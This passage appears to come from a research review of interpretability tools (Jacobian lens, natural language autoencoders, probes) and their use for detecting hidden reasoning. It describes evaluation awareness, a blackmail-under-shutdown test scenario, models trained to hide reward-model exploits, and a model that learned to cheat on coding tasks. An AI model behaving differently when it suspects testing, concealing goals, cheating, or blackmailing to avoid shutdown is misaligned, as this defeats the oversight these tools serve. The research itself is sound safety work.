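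A list of words also leaves out how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct statement about spiders or to a question the model hasn't answered. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. The J-lens also finds almost nothing in the first third of the network, so we can't tell whether those layers contain nothing reportable or represent reportable content in a way the J-lens can't read.

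A deeper worry is that the J-lens selects directions by their effect on which words the model will say, so it isn't surprising that changing them changes the model's reports. The comparison with the remainder of each probe partly addresses this, as does the finding that the same vectors affect unspoken reasoning but not line breaks. But a language model can only produce tokens, and a method that starts from words will tend to miss any reportable contents that don't correspond to particular words.

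### Is it one workspace?

In the same commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, in which shared mechanisms determine what enters and what the contents can affect. The strongest is that this stream works as global workspace theory describes, in that it connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

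Butlin and colleagues think the experiments strongly support the first claim. They see signs of a single stream but aren't yet convinced, because representations could become reportable through many unrelated mechanisms. The J-lens would find all these representations because each affects later words, even if they shared little else. The researchers who ran the experiments have some evidence of shared machinery. When they switched off the 1 percent of attention components that were best at carrying J-space content between positions, Claude's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 percent, while its predicted next token changed at only 5 percent of positions. Butlin and colleagues consider this inconclusive, because the measurements used to choose these components were averages, and each component might carry only a fraction of the J-space.

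Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic and call the discovery a landmark. They also point out differences from the brain. For example, people can usually hold only three or four things in working memory, while about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because many of the vectors stand for related words. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two at any single layer.

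They also wanted evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. In response, the researchers gave Claude inputs that blended two countries' vectors. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 percent of the way through the network, they mostly settled on one country or the other. Readable content starts to appear in the J-space at about this depth, although the researchers measured the change without the J-lens. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that everything in the J-space got there by the same mechanism.

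We need only the weakest of the three claims to judge whether a model can report a hidden step. Most of the evidence for it comes from Claude models, whose parameters are not public. But Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public parameters. Anthropic has also released code for applying the J-lens to such models.

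## Tools that put activations into words

The Jacobian lens produces a list of words, and a researcher still has to work out how they fit together. Newer tools produce whole sentences from an activation, for example that the model plans to end a line with "rabbit" or suspects that a request is a test. A language model, usually a retrained copy of the one the activation came from, writes these sentences. It is therefore unclear whether they are measurements, like a probe's output, or more self-description, as unreliable as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

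A sentence written from an activation depends partly on the activation and partly on what the model writing it has learned about how such sentences usually go. We can trust a claim in the sentence only to the extent that the claim comes from the activation.

### A round trip through English

The best-known of these tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Chalnev independently developed a similar method. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a code and rebuild the input from that code. In an NLA, the code is a few short passages of English.

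An NLA has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, and both start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats these steps:

1. The researchers run the model on some text and save its activation *h* at one token and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. They put *h* into the verbaliser in place of one of the words in a fixed prompt. The prompt asks for a description of the vector. The verbaliser doesn't see the original text.
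3. The verbaliser writes an explanation *z*.
4. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one *h* came from, reads *z* and produces a vector *ĥ*.
5. The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and training adjusts both parts to reduce its average.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each adjustment moves *ĥ* a little closer to *h*. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because it chooses whole words, which can't be adjusted gradually. In the NLAs for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to a smaller error.

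The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²).

If always guessing the mean activation gives an average error of 0.8, and the NLA's average error is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The FVE is 0 for guessing the mean and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The NLAs for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

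The loss doesn't require the explanation to be readable or true. When both parts started as plain copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet ended. The researchers trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it learned in the warm start.

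The verbaliser therefore learned what an explanation looks like from one model's guesses about what another was processing, which is a good reason to suspect that some of its claims are merely plausible. The two parts are less likely to have developed a private code, because the FVE fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

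### Asking about an activation

Another tool, the activation oracle, answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers, often because they wrote the instruction the model was following.

An oracle is convenient for someone who knows what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. For a query about getting past electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so recurring themes in its explanations can't have come from one.

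NLA explanations helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the user's word "vodka", which might have seemed the obvious trigger. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language, and they later found such examples. They probably would not have thought to ask an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian.

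### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to change what a model writes. Claude Opus 4.6, like Claude 3.5 Haiku before it, ended the couplet about the carrot with "rabbit", and the NLA explanation at the line break mentioned rabbits repeatedly. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

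Δ = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text.

They then added this direction to Claude's own activation at the line break, scaled to a strength *α*:

*h*′ = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

Taking the difference cancels much of the error that the reconstructor makes in both versions. When *α* was large enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme.

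The result shows that the words in the explanation correspond to a direction that affects the rhyme. But a direction that contains "mouse" might make any model more likely to write "mouse", even one without a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. Claude had to give a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation of one token in the formula. Steering with the difference between the two versions made Claude give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did.

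This is better evidence that the explanation captured something Claude used to choose a number. But the evidence is fragile, because Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to appear at all when the researchers used Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld add that the steering vector carries the content of the edit into the model, which may then respond as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. In that case, the activation would affect the choice, but we still wouldn't know whether it is a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers.

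### True themes and false details

NLA explanations often contain plainly false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned the source *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of such false claims was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training.

The explanations' claims about the general theme of a text are more often true than their claims about names or quotations, and even the false claims are usually related to the subject. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details.

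They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, that rewarded claims it could verify against the text and penalised claims it could refute. Using the judge throughout training made the explanations vague and cautious, so they used it only briefly at the end. The judge can check whether a text mentions a Korean king, but it can't check claims about what the model was doing when it processed the name. Claims of this kind matter most here, and the judge was instructed to ignore them.

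### Silent mathematics

Maths problems are a good test of whether an NLA can reveal hidden steps, because we know roughly what steps a solution needs. In 2026 researchers gave about 900 school competition problems to three open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, and the researchers used NLAs to put the last activation before the answer into words.

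On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma and Llama each got 45 right. In 76 percent of these cases for Gemma and 60 percent for Llama, the explanations before the correct answer hinted at a step that could have led to it. But only 16 percent resembled a line of reasoning, and almost none did before wrong answers.

Even the hints are hard to interpret. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the problems and make up explanations in the style of an NLA. A single invented explanation usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten was about as good. An NLA could therefore recover the problem from the activation and invent a suitable method without detecting the one the model used.

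In one problem, the researchers varied the price of a can of soup. The average activation across these versions was closer to the real activation than any of the three NLAs' reconstructions were. So the NLAs' errors were larger than the differences the price made to the activations. An NLA can make errors this large and still have a high FVE on varied texts, because most of the variation in those activations may come from differences between kinds of text. NLAs for the largest models may be more precise, and the open models may have done little silent reasoning for an NLA to find.

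Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make the explanations more useful. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B and checked whether the explanations mentioned a plausible technique for each problem. The share that did rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may have replaced information about the method with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

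### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this problem is built into the method. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards an explanation for allowing the reconstructor to recover the activation.
2. To do this, the explanation only has to identify the activation, meaning that it distinguishes it from others.
3. An explanation can identify an activation while leaving out what the activation does, or while describing that wrongly.
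4. So successful reconstruction does not show that the explanation correctly describes what the activation does.

They illustrate this with an invented explanation in two parts. The first identifies a state by the apologetic words it responds to, such as "unfortunately". The second characterises the state by giving it a role in producing the output, claiming that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, we could delete the second, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without making the reconstruction worse.

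Characterising words do affect reconstruction, since changing "rewarded" to "penalised" produced a vector that changed Claude's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that the score depends on where a word moves the vector, so a false claim that moves it to the right place scores as well as a true one. We know that the edit to "penalised" had an effect only because the researchers steered the model and looked at its answers.

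The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't rule out reconstruction as evidence of what a state does. If true descriptions usually led to better reconstructions, the score would still be a useful guide. However, two small experiments suggest that it is a poor one.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used an NLA's own reconstructor to choose between explanations of an activation. The reconstructor turned each explanation into a vector, and the method selected the explanation whose vector was closer to the real activation. It selected the right explanation over explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent explanation that differed from the right one by one false claim, it selected the right one only 60.2 percent of the time, where chance is 50. There were just 35 such comparisons, so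 the true figure could be near chance or well above it. Denamganaï also had to treat the NLA's original explanations as true, although they may have contained errors. Still, the method used the real activation, which a human reader of the explanation doesn't have. The false claims were also about the conversation, and such claims are much easier to check than claims about processing.

*Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, by Sood, tests a characterising claim directly. Users stated an opinion before asking a question, and Sood ran the model again without the opinion to find out whether it had changed the answer. He then added a sentence to each explanation saying either that the opinion had changed the answer or that it had not. The true sentence helped reconstruction no more than the false one, and reconstruction was worse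 with either of them than with an unrelated sentence. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument well, although the reconstructor may have been unable to use a sentence so unlike the explanations in its training.

### When other methods confirm an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser is a full language model and might infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given claim. They recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and testing them by other means.

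Their case studies follow this advice. In one, a calculator tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had computed 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph confirmed that features for a number ending in 91 were active while Claude was still processing the question, and that these features outweighed the tool's result. Steering supported the explanation of the rhyme, and the faulty training examples supported the explanation of the Russian replies.

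This is a good defence of those findings, and Šekrst and Geld accept it. But they reply that researchers most want NLAs for behaviour they can't check this way, such as a hidden goal or an unstated suspicion of being tested. When a model is in ordinary use, researchers have no record of its goals to compare with the explanation.

They propose three conditions for using the explanations as evidence. Researchers must test some claims about what a state does in a way that could refute them, such as changing the state and observing the model. Reports should list claims about what a state does separately from claims that only identify it. The standard of evidence should rise with the harm a mistake could do, and the error rate for checkable claims should serve as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest. These conditions are reasonable, and they weaken the reply. Researchers have an independent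 check if they can edit a claim about a hidden goal, steer the model with the difference and see what happens, though it is hard to know what behaviour would confirm the claim.

### Does an explanation add anything?

We can test NLAs for something like privileged access by asking whether an explanation reveals more than an outsider could learn from the transcript.

An NLA explanation sometimes reveals more than the model can report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of an old book and the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. So the explanations contained information that the model had represented but did not use well in its reports. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger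 model, read only the text and was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the text or the explanations, so a capable outside reader wouldn't have needed the explanations.

NLAs are much less useful for explaining why a model gave its answer. Sood applied two NLAs for small Qwen and Gemma models to prompts that favoured one answer, then trained a simple classifier on the words of the NLAs' explanations. On one set of survey questions, the classifier predicted which answer the prompt favoured (AUROC 0.814) and which answer the model gave (0.992). It was only slightly better than chance at detecting whether the prompt had changed the answer (0.601), and no better at this than a classifier given only the model's answer.

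This may be because the activations don't contain the information. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this for a similar test with misleading hints, where neither longer training nor better NLAs improved the results. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and other activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. But in one of Sood's experiments, the activation did contain information that the verbaliser left out. The model was told that most people had chosen a certain answer, and a probe detected the influence with an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.577 for the verbaliser's explanations.

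An NLA explanation is a measurement in one respect, because its content depends on the activation and can include information missing from the model's output. Its claims about why the model acted are closer to a self-description, because training does not reward the verbaliser or the model for getting them right.

### Recognising a test in silence

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. People use tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, and the prediction fails if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Developers usually look for statements such as "this is probably a test" in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing.

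In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. When the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of the tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent. The drop in spontaneous mentions therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was worse at recognising tests. However, the question itself may have prompted the model to look for signs of a test, so its answers don't show that it had recognised the tests while it was responding.

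Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested. They chose 50 tokens at random from each response and counted the response as aware if the NLA's explanation of any of them referred to a test. More than 5 percent of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as aware, both about designing evaluations.

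The absolute figures mean little, because they depend on the number of tokens. If each explanation had an independent 0.1 percent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, a response with 50 explanations would have about a 5 percent chance of being flagged. At 1 percent per explanation, that would rise to about 39 percent. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. The measure rose when the researchers pushed Claude's activations in a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the opposite way. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

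The NLA also missed known cases. In one test, an AI assistant learns from a company's emails that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude mentioned the test in its written reasoning more often than the NLA detected it. The tokens chosen for explanation were often far from the mention, but even the explanations of tokens near it didn't reveal it.

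The Jacobian lens provides stronger evidence of an effect on behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in a version of the blackmail test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the vectors for these and similar words, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark". The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 responses.

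This shows that the state behind these words was one reason Claude didn't attempt blackmail. It was not the only one, because the altered model still declined in 93 percent of cases, usually on ethical grounds. However, the unaltered model openly called the situation a test in most of its responses, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same state affects behaviour without being mentioned.

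Probes take less compute to run on every response. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one that uses the differences within 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task once as a user's request and once as a test. Because the paired prompts match in style, length and topic, the probe is unlikely to be detecting one of those instead. But the test prompts openly mention a benchmark or a test, so the probe may have learned to detect that wording rather than the model's own inference that it is being tested.

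Differences in a model's behaviour can show that something about a test affects it, even when its reasoning doesn't mention a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to add type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a program expects, more often in test-like settings. When the reasoning contained no detectable mention of a test, a Nemotron model still added type hints 7.0 percent more often in those settings, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model added them 65.3 percent more often. Probes trained only on non-coding tasks could still distinguish test-like settings from others, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71. This is good evidence that mentioning a test, behaving differently in one and representing one internally do not always occur together.

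### A belief or a reaction to artificial prompts?

None of these results requires the model to believe that it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that the NLA experiments would have had the same results if the state encoded only that a prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark. A more realistic prompt is less artificial and also gives the model fewer reasons to suspect a test, so we can't tell from the resulting change whether the state encoded artificiality or suspicion of a test.

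In the steering experiment, the researchers took a direction from two matched prompts, only one of which said that the model was being tested. When they added the direction, the NLA explanations mentioned tests more often. This shows that an NLA can detect the idea of a test when someone has put it there. It doesn't show that the idea was present when Claude answered an ordinary benchmark question.

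The words that Gurnee and colleagues removed are just as ambiguous. "Fictional" could reflect a suspicion that researchers are watching, or a judgment that the emails read like poorly written fiction. A model that considered the story invented might decline to blackmail anyone without representing that someone was testing it.

Separating the cues would give better evidence. Researchers could write a test that looks like an ordinary request except for one sentence stating that it is a test. They could also collect real requests that look like exam questions. A state that represents being tested should be active when the sentence is present, and inactive on the exam-like requests once the model is told they are real. A state that represents artificiality should show the opposite pattern. If the state were a belief, it should also combine with other information. For example, a model told that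 only its arithmetic was being tested should take more care with its arithmetic than with its politeness.

The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to trust a test. If Claude is less likely to attempt blackmail when the emails look invented, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour with real ones, whatever the state represents. The difference matters more for improving the test, because more realistic prompts should solve the problem if the model only reacts to artificiality, but may not be enough if it can infer from other evidence that it is being tested.

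### Models with planted traits

Researchers can't look up an ordinary model's beliefs or goals, so they test their tools on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a particular trait. They can then check a tool's answer against that trait.

In the simplest kind, a model has a secret word that it must not reveal. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took the difference between these models' activations and those of the original models, and gave it to an NLA. The NLA's explanations revealed the secret word for most of the models.

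A harder case is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that all reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

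Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent try to find this out. The agent was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model and use various tools. With an NLA, it could sometimes identify the root cause without access to the training data, which it could not reliably do with earlier tools. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, although the NLA's own training text didn't include the documents about it. The NLA helped the agent find what connected the individual preferences, but it did not help the agent find many more of them.

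The Jacobian lens gave a similar result for a model with the same hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words even when the prompt was only a request to multiply 17 by 23, and they never appeared for a model without that objective. The logit lens did not show either word.

These successes may not carry over to ordinary models. The researchers planted the trait partly through documents that describe it in words, so it's not surprising that tools that produce words could find it. A goal that a model picked up gradually from rewards might have no such description. The NLA also started as a copy of the model organism, so it had indirectly learned from the Oxford documents. It worked at a layer where earlier research had found features for the bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific preferences but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't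 know which layer to choose.

The words may also reflect what a model has read rather than what it intends. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that first read documents about cheating on programming tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. After the model had only read the documents, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already common in its J-space on ordinary coding prompts. Reinforcement learning made them more common, so they may partly reflect the cheating. But an auditor who saw "secretly" in the J-space couldn't have told from that alone whether the model cheated or had only read about cheating.

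Evaluation awareness is harder to plant than a secret word because it varies from prompt to prompt. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, while seldom mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign then serves as a label for each response. The table gives the share of responses with the sign when the system prompt identified the model as one that follows this rule, with and without an added statement that the interaction was an evaluation:

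| Prompts | No statement | Told it was an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench, requests for harmful help | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat, conversations with real users | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment, scenarios in which the model acts as an agent | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The sign depends on more than the exam format, because it appeared on almost all the HarmBench prompts when they plainly stated that the model was being evaluated. Without that statement, the model mostly recognised tests that looked like exams. In the last row, the model left out the sign even when the prompt stated that it was being evaluated, so a missing sign doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise a test.

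Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten probes, an activation oracle and 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, but not an NLA. None did consistently better than chance, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

This result is hard to reconcile with the successes of Montoya and colleagues, whose probes also detected planted behaviour. One difference is that Donnelly and colleagues built every tool on the original model, so that the tools could not learn what the sign meant. The tools may have worked less well on the retrained model. The model may also have recognised some tests only after the point where the tools read its activations. Finally, the sign is a self-report the model learned to write, so it could be wrong in the same ways as any other self-report.
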